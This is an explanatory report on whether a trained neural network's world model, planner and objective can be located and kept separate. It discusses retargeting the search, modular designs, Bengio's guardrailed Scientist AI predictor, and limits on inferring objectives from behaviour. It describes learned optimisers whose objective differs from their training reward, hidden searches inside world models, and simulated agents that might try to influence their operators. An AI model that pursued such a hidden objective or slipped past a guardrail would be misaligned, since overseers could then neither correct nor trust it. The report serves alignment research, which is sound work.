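# Separating a trained neural network into a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective, and checking where each sits

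## The three parts, and what it means for each to be in its place

An agent that pursues a goal has to perform three functions. The world model represents the agent's surroundings and predicts what follows from events and actions. The optimisation procedure, also known as the planner or the search, generates possible actions and compares them. The objective determines which outcomes count as better. Engineers can build these as three separate programs, but many current AI systems are produced by training one large neural network, and nothing in training forces the three functions into separate places. Researchers have therefore asked whether they can locate separate parts for these functions in a trained network, or train a network to have them, and whether anyone could then verify that no part holds content belonging to another. They have partial answers, but nobody appears to have carried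 out and verified the whole separation on a capable system.

If the world model were in a known place, an engineer could read what information a system holds without having to separate it from what the system is aiming at. The engineer could also inspect an objective whose location was known, or replace it and keep the rest, which is the idea behind a proposal called retargeting the search. Faults would be easier to trace too. The survey preprint *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that mixing up model and planner hides whether an error came from wrong predictions, a wrong objective or a poor search, and makes it harder to reuse one model with several planners.

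### Networks and training

A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic steps, usually arranged in layers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and each layer multiplies and adds them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The multipliers are the network's parameters, which stay fixed in ordinary use. The intermediate results are its activations, which vary with the input. A module is a set of parameters or activations with a stated function and a stated interface, the channel through which it passes information to the rest of the network. A module may be scattered across the network rather than confined to a layer or another block that a diagram would show.

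Training sets the parameters. In gradient descent, a program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, makes all the changes at once, and repeats this many times. Training is end-to-end when one final error signal adjusts all modules together. The programmers choose the error measure and the network's layout, but they do not write the individual parameters, so they have to find out afterwards where any given piece of content is located.

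Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy maps what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a policy, an environment, a reward signal and a value function among the elements of a reinforcement learning system, and treats a model of the environment as an optional part of the algorithm. A network may still form a model of its surroundings when the algorithm doesn't call for one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites a report of map-like representations in navigation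 agents whose training included no explicit model.

### What each part is, and what it is easily confused with

Li and colleagues use "world model" in a narrow sense, to mean an internal representation of the current state of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into a position on a simplified floor plan and computes its motor commands from that position. They leave the effects of actions for later work. In model-based reinforcement learning, the term also covers the effects of actions, and a planner needs both the current state and the state a move would lead to. In either sense, the claim that a network has a world model is about what is inside the network. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit that program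 with a model of the game.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference for the optimisation procedure. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent also fits the definition, since it searches through possible parameters, so a trained network with a planner inside involves two optimisers. The planner compares actions while the agent acts, and the training algorithm updates the policy's parameters on a slower time scale, as Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*. In this report, "optimisation procedure" means only the planner.

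A trained network's objective may differ from the reward used to train it, though textbooks encourage readers to confuse the two. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", which is a fair description of the problem the programmer poses but may be false of the trained network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the network's output no longer depends on the criterion used to train it, only on whatever criterion its parameters now contain. They imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door or to a red object.

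Turner (2022) goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward is best understood as strengthening some computations in the network over others, and that trained agents will probably not come to pursue reward for its own sake. A later note in the essay restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards it collects. The essay drew critical replies, and its prediction about trained agents is open to dispute. Even if the prediction is wrong, the red doors example shows that reward and objective can differ.

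A value function is also not an objective, although both assign numbers to situations. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards under a given policy, so it depends on the layout of the environment as well as on the objective. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. If somebody builds a wall that lengthens the route from 15 steps to 17, the value drops by 0.02, even though the outcome is exactly as good as before. Chu and colleagues call the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and they count a value function among the forms a planner can take. This separates prediction from choice, but it doesn't separate search from the objective, as the three-part split requires.

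### An agent among apples and pears

An agent moves one square at a time on a grid where some squares hold an apple or a pear. A round ends when the agent steps on a piece of fruit. The agent has three modules. M takes a square and a move and returns the square where the agent will be next. S uses M to predict where different sequences of moves lead. U scores each predicted step 1 if it lands on an apple and 0 otherwise. S adds up the scores for each sequence with a discount factor of 0.9, so an apple three moves away is worth 0.81, and picks the sequence with the highest total. The agent therefore takes the shortest path to the nearest apple.

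Now an engineer replaces U with a module that gives 1 for a pear and 0 for an apple. If every part is in its place, the agent walks to the nearest pear with the same skill. Misplaced content is knowledge, preferences or search stored in a module whose stated function doesn't include it. It can spoil the replacement in at least four ways.

The world model M may wrongly predict that squares with pears are blocked. While U rewards apples, this error doesn't lower the agent's score as long as it can reach an apple. Stepping on a pear would end the round with a score of 0, so no best plan crosses a pear square anyway. The aversion to pears is then in the world model, as a false prediction about walls. If U is changed to reward pears, M still predicts that no sequence of moves reaches one, so every plan scores 0 and the agent wanders or stands still.

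S might never propose the move onto a pear. This doesn't hurt the apple-seeking agent either, because S leaves out only sequences that would have lost the comparison. After the replacement, M would predict the step onto the pear correctly and U would score it correctly, but S never proposes it. From outside, this failure looks exactly like the one with the blocked squares. To tell them apart, the engineer has to bypass S, give M a square beside a pear and the move onto the pear, and check what M predicts.

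U may score squares near apples highly because it has stored the route. Let Φ(s) be the best total available from square s under the apple objective. It is 1 at one step from the apple, 0.9 at two steps, 0.81 at three, and 0 on a fruit square, where the round is over. Suppose U adds 0.9 × Φ(next square) − Φ(current square) to the score of each move. For a step from distance three to distance two, the addition is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81, which is 0. For a step the wrong way, from two to three, it is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, which is −0.171. Over a complete plan, with the usual discounting, the positive part of each addition cancels the negative part of the following one. This leaves −Φ(starting square), which is the same for every plan that ends on a fruit, so the ranking of complete plans and the agent's behaviour do not change.

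This is an instance of a theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 and that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. Adding a term of this form, known as potential-based shaping, preserves the set of optimal policies. Without further assumptions about the environment or the reward, the only other transition-based changes guaranteed to do this are rescaling the reward by a positive factor and shifting it by a constant. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and the same paper warns against extending related equivalence results to arbitrary learning rules or to neural networks without qualification.

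The stored route may have kept training from producing an S that searches more than one move ahead. A plan cut off after one move has no later terms to cancel its 0.9 × Φ(next square), so that term remains and guides S to the apple. An S that looks only one move ahead will therefore take perfect routes. When the engineer installs a U that gives 1 for a pear and 0 for everything else, this S finds only zeros unless a pear is on the next square. This happens even though M and the new U are sound, because most of the planning was stored in the old U.

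A stored route can also go out of date. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) describes how this happens to reward functions inferred from an expert's behaviour. If such a function scores a square together with a move, using a landing square worked out in advance from the old map, its scores no longer match the map once it changes, and even a complete search can then go wrong. To exclude this, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward disentangled from the dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of movement rules in a given class. A U that scores only the fruit meets this definition on any map, but one that contains directions for a particular map generally does not.

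Finally, M may contain a search of its own. Suppose M first computes the shortest route to the nearest apple, then returns correct squares for the moves along that route and "no movement" for all others. S still generates its sequences and compares their scores, but only the route M has selected leads anywhere. The agent behaves as it should until U changes. M then continues to select routes to apples, so S cannot find routes to whatever else the new U rewards. This M is itself an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and because its search needs a target, it must also hold a second copy of the old objective. Switching off S would therefore not remove all planning from the system.

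Whether a search inside M is misplaced depends on M's stated function. If the grid held a second fruit picker who planned ahead, M would have to predict that picker's moves. A search that M used for this would be in its place, and might be the best way to make the prediction.

As long as the objective remains apples, all four faulty agents collect the same reward as the sound one, so the agent that training produces will depend on the layout of the network, the learning algorithm and the choice of training grids.

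### Four conditions

The example suggests what an engineer would have to show before calling a part well placed.

1. The part suffices for its function. M predicts the result of every move, including moves onto pears; S finds high-scoring plans for whatever scores U supplies; U ranks outcomes without help.
2. The function is absent elsewhere. No map in U, no search in M, no preference for apples in M or S.
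3. The rest of the network uses the part.
4. The engineer can replace the part on its own, and only the matching aspect of behaviour changes.

The third condition is needed because a network can contain a part that has no effect on its behaviour. M might hold a flawless map while the agent's moves come from a table of stored reactions that bypasses it. A probe, a small model trained to read a given variable from a network's activations, would find the map but could not show that anything depends on it. To test for dependence, researchers use ablation, switching off or overwriting part of the network to see what is lost, or a causal intervention, changing an internal activation to check whether behaviour shifts as their hypothesis predicts. On the grid, they would move the apple on M's internal map and leave the real apple where it was. If the agent walks to the false location, it is using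 the map.

The swap test checks the fourth condition by replacing one module with another of the same type and seeing whether anything else about the behaviour changes. This condition does not quite follow from the other three. Suppose that M predicts every move correctly and returns the squares that hold pears, but omits the pears' colour because colour never affected the score. M suffices for every objective that ignores colour, but a new U that rewards only ripe pears fails for lack of information, even though no content is in the wrong place. Each condition therefore has to specify the range of objectives and maps for which it holds. In the definition by Fu and colleagues, the class of movement rules sets this range for rewards. The opposite fault is leakage, in which information crosses an interface that was not meant to carry it. This would happen, for instance, if the squares that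 M returns also encoded which of them lie on the way to an apple.

Absence elsewhere is the hardest of the four conditions to show. A researcher can support the others with demonstrations, though these cover only the cases tried. Absence is a claim about every other place in the network and every form in which the content might be stored there. A probe that finds nothing may have been too simple, or may have been applied to activations from situations in which the content plays no role. Exhaustive testing is possible only in tiny worlds. A ten-by-ten grid with the agent, one apple and one pear has 970,200 arrangements, and a computer can query M on all of them. With five apples and five pears, there are about 4 × 10¹⁷. Even a complete check would establish only that M returns the right squares, so an M that runs a search for apples and then discards the result would pass.

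## Proposals to separate the parts, and the dispute over whether trained networks come apart

To know where each of the three parts sits, researchers have proposed either looking for them in a trained network or building them separately from the start. Some would keep only the world model and discard the rest. Many of the proposals appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers post early-stage arguments. These proposals rest mostly on reasoning, with little experimental evidence.

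### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes that an engineer with excellent tools for reading what a network's parameters and activations represent could "just retarget the search". The engineer would find the network's internal concept of whatever it should aim at, such as the user's intention, and an internal search process that can work towards different targets. The engineer would then rewire that process, or set its input, so that the chosen concept becomes its target.

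On the grid of apples and pears, this would mean finding S inside a trained network, finding the activations that represent pears in M, and feeding them to S as the target. The network needs a place in S for the target, but not a separate module U.

The procedure relies on inspection tools and does not require the network to have a particular layout. It does interfere with training, because Wentworth expects that engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly while it is still forming. If they waited until the end, the system might already be capable and have a bad target. He assumes that training produces a retargetable search at all, and that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. This is the conjecture that the structure of the world leads different learners, including humans, to summarise it using many of the same concepts. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search*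 (2022), he defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. Such a process need not list whole plans and compare them. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops may first look for a free hour, then pick the shop nearest to wherever they will be, and leave the exact route for later.

Wentworth claims that retargeting would completely eliminate the problem of a network having an objective other than the intended one, although people would still have to choose a good target. He doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Even for weaker systems, his three steps do not guarantee that the problem is eliminated, because redirecting S would not change any second search inside M.

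### Keeping the world model and discarding the rest

Ruthenis, in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, argues that engineers would need to interpret only the world model. They would choose a concept from it as the target. They could then train the existing system further until it aimed at that concept, or retarget its search. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy on top of it, which would remove any objective the old policy had acquired. Or they could run a hand-written general search algorithm on the world model. One commenter thought that adjusting the existing system was by far the least promising of these options.

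All the routes need inspection tools that work on the world model, and the second also needs a training run. Ruthenis assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that a capable network has one world model in a consistent format. If so, engineers could work out the format once instead of deciphering concepts one at a time. Ruthenis sees no reason to expect such a format in a network's heuristics, the rules of thumb that link particular situations to particular actions.

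Ruthenis's own account of world models raises a problem for the plan to keep the world model and discard the rest. Ruthenis divides a world model into a store of concepts and an engine that simulates situations, and speculates that the engine draws on the agent's heuristics. Someone who vividly imagines walking through a dark forest feels afraid and expects predators, and Ruthenis attributes this expectation to heuristics outside the store of concepts. If that is right, some of the knowledge needed for prediction is in the policy, and engineers who discard the policy lose that knowledge.

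Another commenter objected that a world model can divide up the same world in many ways, and that training influences which divisions the model represents. An engineer who inspects a fixed network may therefore find several rough matches for a concept, or none. Ruthenis conceded that this could be true of "human values" but expected other targets, such as corrigibility (an AI system's openness to correction), to be more definite.

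Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda* (2025) drops the trained agent and proposes synthesising a world model alone, in a symbolic language that people can read. A compression process would look for the shortest exact description of a large body of data, with length counted in a language such as Python. Ruthenis expects the shortest description to have layers, because storing what many cells have in common once, at the level of the organ or the body, shortens the description. A description consisting of a neural network would be long, since it would have to specify every parameter.

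This plan needs a method of synthesis instead of inspection tools, and nobody has such a method yet. Ruthenis splits the work into three problems. The first is learning an abstraction from many samples that share it. Ruthenis estimates that the theory for this is well developed and looks tractable. The second is recognising a known abstraction in a new form, of which Ruthenis has an informal understanding. The third is cutting raw data into suitable samples, for which Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas.

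Commenters doubted that a good world model can do without agents. One argued that there are endless facts to discover, even about the wrinkles in a shirt, and that only an agent that wants something has a reason to study some and ignore others. Ruthenis answered that the choice of training data can make this selection, and that a human operator can combine the model's concepts as needed. Another commenter argued that agents shape so much of the world that an accurate model has to include them, and that some simulated agents might try to influence whoever runs the simulation. Ruthenis counts this among the main ways the project could fail, and suggests using biology or physics data that contains no agents. That would limit the model to questions that depend little on people's decisions.

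### Designs with separate modules

The parts are easier to find if programmers built them in. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a type of model-based reinforcement learning in which the source code defines the world model and the value function as separate data structures. The programmers may not be able to interpret either one, but they can locate both in the computer's memory. They also wrote the planning procedure, so they know that planning happens and roughly how.

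The architecture specifies where each part is but not what it contains. Finding the value function is not enough to locate the objective, because the two are different things. Byrnes's agent also learns a reward model, which predicts the immediate reward at each step and so is closer to U. The agent learns both the value function and the reward model from experience, by simple rules that might, for example, raise the value of whatever it is thinking about when an unexpected reward arrives. Byrnes therefore expects the agent's aims to differ from the reward.

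If engineers could find a concept in the world model with inspection tools, they could set its value by hand. Byrnes suggests finding the concept of the reward signal and locking its desirability at neutral, so that the agent doesn't come to seek reward for its own sake. A commenter under Wentworth's post favours the same kind of intervention but listed some obstacles. The agent has to get safely through the period before it has learned the relevant concepts, and its concepts may stop fitting when it considers plans unlike anything it has met.

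Byrnes also describes a variant that would be easier to control. Dozens of learned functions each assess one aspect of a plan, such as the chance that it leads to a large meal, and a short, readable formula combines the assessments. He thinks brains do something similar, with hunger adding points to plans that lead to food and a full stomach subtracting them. An engineer could change the formula without retraining the functions, much as one could replace U on the grid. However, a new formula might need something that none of the functions assess.

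*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), written under Wentworth by participants in a research training programme, combines separate modules with a procedure for obtaining the objective. It assumes a future system like EfficientZero, an existing program that plans with a learned model, but with a much larger world model and a better search. LeCun also specifies the parts in advance in his modular architecture, which the post cites for comparison.

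The world model is trained only to predict observations accurately. A program called the Agentometer, with help from a classifier, then searches the world model for the operator, who is the person whose preferences the system should serve. It also estimates the operator's policy. A second program, the Utiliscope, uses this estimate to assign probabilities to different utility functions, which score sequences of the world model's internal states. The engineers attach a hand-written search only when the result is good enough. This search picks the actions whose predicted consequences score highest.

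The Utiliscope favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator is good at satisfying. Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, and p(U) the probability that a randomly drawn policy scores higher on U than the operator does. In its basic form, the method gives U a weight proportional to 2^(−K(U)) / p(U). Suppose one candidate takes 20 bits and a random policy beats the operator with probability 2^(−16), which gives a weight of 2^(−4). A simpler candidate takes 10 bits, but a random policy beats the operator a quarter of the time, so its weight is 2^(−8). The longer function is 16 times as probable because the operator is much better at satisfying it. A function that rewarded exactly what the operator does would make the operator look perfect, but its program would be very long, which would lower its weight.

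The group has run a simple example with very small sets of policies, utility functions and environments. To calculate p(U) in a real system, the Agentometer would have to identify the operator's policy inside a neural world model and replace it with other policies. According to the post, it is unclear even in principle how to identify the computations in such a network. The architecture and separate training keep the modules distinct, but the objective still depends on inspection tools that do not exist.

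The boundaries also don't guarantee that each module holds only its own content. Learned heuristics speed up the hand-written search, and the world model has to represent agents, so either could come to contain a search with its own target. In notes at the end of the post, one author calls this the main problem with the approach. Another now expects highly capable systems to have a powerful learned search inside a network trained end to end, which would leave little room for the design. A third still thinks modularity may make alignment easier, but less than he had hoped.

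### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero want to keep goals from forming in the world model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of their proposal, called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the Bayesian posterior Pₙ(y | x). This posterior is the probability of y given x that results from updating a prior P₀ on a fixed dataset of n examples.

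They place two requirements on training. First, a preprocessing step must record most text as a claim that somebody made. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The dataset records only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to judge separately whether the product is safe. Text in which people express goals likewise becomes evidence to explain, so that the Predictor does not simply learn to imitate it. The second requirement, consequence invariance, is that each training update must depend only on the dataset and the prior, never on what happened after somebody used a prediction. This rules out forms of reinforcement learning whose reward favours some future states of the world over others.

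The system acts only through a scaffold of ordinary code that people can audit. Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of specified harms compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a threshold. In the three-way split, the Predictor is the world model, and the scaffold contains the choice among actions and the criteria for it. Some search remains inside the Predictor, because a learned component called the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, such as a proof sketch, that help to answer a query. This search is consistent with the split if it serves only prediction. The division between knowledge and inference may also be hard to inspect. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both the world model and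 the engine that reasons with it.

The proposal addresses the hardest of the four conditions, the absence of content from other places, with a theorem about training. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that Predictors that make such coordinated errors are very rare among those that training could start from, and that nothing in consequence-invariant training selects for them. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The theorem doesn't provide a test for a finished Predictor, and the strength of its guarantee depends on how rare the dangerous ones are. It also doesn't cover misuse or errors caused by too little data. The paper states what preprocessing must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it.

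### Why training might keep the parts apart

Retargeting, and any plan to extract a world model from a finished agent, will work only if ordinary training has already separated the parts. Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect a single world model. One is that the planner and many heuristics all have to look up the same concepts. They could not all do this if a concept's format kept changing or differed between them, so Ruthenis expects a stable format to develop.

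Planning for distant consequences also favours a shared model. A network that plays chess and debates people could keep two unconnected models if the tasks never affected each other. But when a person argues with the network during a chess match, the argument distracts them from the board, and their style of play reveals how they think. A planner could even start an argument to win the game, which would take knowledge of both chess and debate. Because no one can tell in advance which facts will matter to a plan, Ruthenis concludes that the planner must have access to all of them.

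These arguments support shared access to knowledge better than they support a world model free of preferences, because a world model with a stable format can still contain preferences.

Wentworth makes the case for a separable search. Someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same method with different endpoints. A network that solves problems like this benefits from a search that accepts many targets. Wentworth adds that training tends to find compact solutions. If a solution needs few parameters, the rest can take many values without spoiling it, so it fills a larger share of parameter space. One general routine needs fewer parameters than a collection of special ones, provided that training covers varied problems and the network's architecture can express the routine.

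### Why training might mix them

In the thread under Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that search takes a lot of computation compared with heuristics. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations can't go through 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it generates. If those plans all suit the old objective, as with the S that never proposed stepping onto a pear, an engineer who changes only the standard for choosing among them gains little.

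Another participant in the thread agreed that the generator contributes most to finding good plans on large problems, but pointed out that choosing among its proposals still helps. If plan quality is normally distributed and the network ranks plans perfectly, the best of 100 random plans will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. After retargeting, however, the generator may produce few plans that are good for the new goal, in which case selection starts from a much lower mean.

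Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to equate search with trying plans one by one. The search algorithm A* instead extends the most promising partial routes, judged by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. Shah answered that with such an algorithm, an engineer would have to replace the estimate as well as the goal, because good estimates are highly specific to their goals. Wentworth thought that a network could produce estimates by a general method, which is to drop some of the constraints and solve the easier problem. In a maze without walls, for example, the shortest path to any destination is a straight line, and its length is a usable estimate for the real maze. This estimate depends on the environment but works for every destination in it.

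They then found that they had different networks in mind. Shah had pictured a network that is one large search for a single goal, and asked why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth had pictured a network that repeatedly calls a search routine on subproblems. He proposed setting only the target of the outermost call and letting the routine choose its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail there. He still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training tasks, with search in a minor role. Their remaining disagreement was about which kind of network training would produce.

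Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with full power to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it was possible, since people take on new jobs and goals all the time, but expected the result to be unlike a normal person, because most people act out of habit and seldom use their general search.

A third participant brought up Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If its goal became to have as many pawns as possible, the search could stay, but the rules for judging a position and the tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good replacements would require a new learning process. Wentworth accepted that such pressure towards specialisation exists, but replied that highly specialised systems will not be generally intelligent, and that most of the extreme risk comes from generally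 intelligent systems.

Another reply was that a retargeted system only has to be good enough at its new goal, not as good as it was at the old one. The Stockfish commenter feared that such a system would lose out to unmodified systems even under moderate competition. Showing that the search is separable would not settle this part of the dispute, which is about how much loss of skill people can accept.

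Mixing preferences into the world model can also save effort. Ruthenis gives the example of a driving system that learns about clouds, because rain affects visibility and handling, but discards the information about aircraft in its training data. Its choice of what to represent already reflects the task. A category such as "obstacle" goes further, since it combines a description of an object with a judgement about what to do near it. A neutral world model would have to support distinctions that its current objective never uses, and training that rewards success on one objective does not reward keeping them.

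End-to-end training further blurs the boundaries between the parts, because it adjusts the planner to the objective it has been serving and the world model to the queries the planner makes. *Finding Goals in the World Model* acknowledges that this integration may use computing power more efficiently, and that end-to-end systems will probably reach general intelligence first. But it argues that separate modules should need less data, because their layout builds in assumptions that an undivided network has to learn. Both claims may be true, in which case which approach does better depends on whether data or computing power is scarcer.

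### What each side would expect an experiment to find

Nobody in the thread specified a test, but the two positions imply different results. Suppose an engineer finds the activations that hold a network's target and overwrites them with a target never used in training. If Wentworth is right about capable networks, the network should pursue the new target with much of its former skill. If Shah and the Stockfish commenter are right, its skill should drop, and the drop should be larger the less the new target resembles the old one. The engineer could also record which plans the network generates. A general search would produce different plans for the new target, whereas a collection of heuristics would keep producing much the same ones.

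Another test applies to a single shared world model: changing one fact in it should change every prediction and plan that depends on that fact. Ruthenis admits that edits to facts in language models have not spread this consistently, and suspects both that researchers have not yet found the real world model in these systems and that a unified model becomes useful only at a higher level of capability. If the second explanation is right, edits should spread more completely as systems improve, but no single failure can refute it unless someone specifies that level.

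Training new policies on an extracted world model would test whether preferences have shaped its categories. A neutral model should support many kinds of objectives, while one shaped by its old objective should work well for similar objectives and badly for those that need distinctions the old one didn't require.

Failing to find search in a network would be harder to interpret than finding it. *Searching for Search* points out that search algorithms are much more varied than the usual examples suggest, and that researchers have little idea which of them neural networks learn. A network that seems to use only heuristics may therefore contain a search that nobody has recognised. Planning found in a small network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban shows that training can produce search, although a network that plans well for one goal may be unable to plan for another.

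## What behaviour alone can reveal about the parts

Retargeting a network's search or extracting its world model requires tools for reading activations. Behaviour is easier to obtain, since an observer can record what an agent does in many situations even if its parameters are secret. What the observer can infer about the world model, planner and objective depends on what they already know. If they know nothing about the planner, any objective is consistent with the behaviour. An observer who can set the agent's goals, and knows that it is good at achieving them, can work out how its surroundings behave, but not where in the network this knowledge is stored.

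### One policy, many pairs of planner and objective

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an observer can infer what people want from what they do. The argument also applies to artificial agents. It assumes that the observer knows exactly how the environment responds to actions and has the agent's complete policy π, so further observation would add nothing. The observer has to split π into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which maps each reward function to the policy that an agent with that planner would follow. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

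The planner in this sense includes all the agent's skill and biases. In the three-way split, it covers the search S and any mistakes in the world model M, since an agent that wrongly treats a square as blocked will plan poorly.

On the grid of apples and pears, suppose the nearest apple is three moves to the left and the nearest pear is two moves to the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plan to reach the apple scores 0.81 and the plan to reach the pear scores 0. The agent goes left. The table lists four pairs that fit this behaviour and shows what each planner would do if an engineer changed the objective to 1 for a pear and 0 for everything else.

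| Planner | Objective | Why the agent goes to the apple | With the pear objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the plan with the highest total | 1 for an apple | 0.81 is the highest total | Goes to the nearest pear |
| Anti-rational: picks the plan with the lowest total | −1 for an apple | −0.81 is the lowest total | Avoids pears |
| Indifferent: ignores the objective and outputs π | 0 for everything | π says left | Still goes to the apple |
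| Greedy: picks the move with the highest immediate score | 1 for each move that π makes, 0 for any other | Left scores 1 | Finds a pear only if one is on the next square |

The swap test in the last column distinguishes all four. An observer who only watches the agent cannot run this test, because the agent always acts on the objective it already has.

Watching the agent on more maps can distinguish between objectives that recommend the same route on one map and different routes on others, but it can't separate the objective from the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define an anti-rational planner, which does with any reward function R what the rational planner does with −R. Given −R, it therefore produces the same policy as the rational planner given R, on every map. In fact, every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. If someone builds a helper to act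 on the inferred objective, then whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret, the shortfall from the best attainable return, at least half the worst possible regret.

### Why the simplest pair need not be the right one

Occam's razor would have the observer choose the simplest pair that fits, but the indifferent, greedy and anti-rational pairs are at most slightly more complex than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A program that produces any fitting pair (p, R) becomes a program for π with an added instruction to apply p to R. A program for π becomes a program for the indifferent pair with an added instruction to ignore the objective and output π. So K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is the length of the two instructions. If the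 true pair takes 10,000 bits and the instructions take 50, the indifferent pair takes at most 10,050. A similar argument covers the greedy pair, and the anti-rational pair needs only two extra minus signs.

They also argue, without a proof, that the true pair for a human being is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to record which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the resulting choices, while the true pair must also specify what people would have paid without the bias. If so, a preference for simpler pairs would favour the wrong ones.

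This second step is weaker for an artificial agent without biases. For a well-built grid agent, the true pair is a short search, S, and a one-line objective, U, that gives 1 for an apple. There may be no shorter program for the agent's policy, and preferring the simpler pair then gives a near tie instead of a wrong answer. But the shortest program for the policy may well run S with U, in which case the "indifferent" planner would itself contain both. Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner only by its inputs and outputs, so their pairs don't describe what the program stores or where.

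Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Minimising only the length of the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and minimising only the length of the planner favours the greedy one. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex, but a pair that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest can meet that requirement. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one that gives the true pair a one-character name.

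### Assumptions about rationality, and evidence from inside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that the observer can't get from observation. People must share some of these, because they often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being irrational.

A common assumption in machine learning is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that its probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's value. This rules out the anti-rational planner. However, it treats errors as random, so an agent that makes the same error every time will look as though it wanted the result. If M wrongly marks a corridor as blocked, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer that the agent dislikes the corridor, and so will mistake a fault in the world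 model for part of the objective.

The Utiliscope also assumes the operator is competent, since it favours utility functions that the operator is good at satisfying. Someone who always walks to the nearest apple is worse at avoiding apples than nearly any random policy, so the negated objective, avoiding apples, gets little weight.

Another way to break the tie is to look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the tens. The two objectives are opposites, and Alice is rational in both cases, so the ambiguity here is between her objective and her beliefs about Bob's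 hand.

If Alice were a program, we could settle the question by reading the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. But this method works only if the variable that looks like a chance of winning really is one, and the activations of a trained network aren't labelled.

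### Reading transition probabilities from an agent's choices

The observer can learn more if the agent accepts goals as input and reliably achieves them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment. Their observer supplies the goal, assumes the agent is competent and infers the environment, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the environment and tries to infer the objective.

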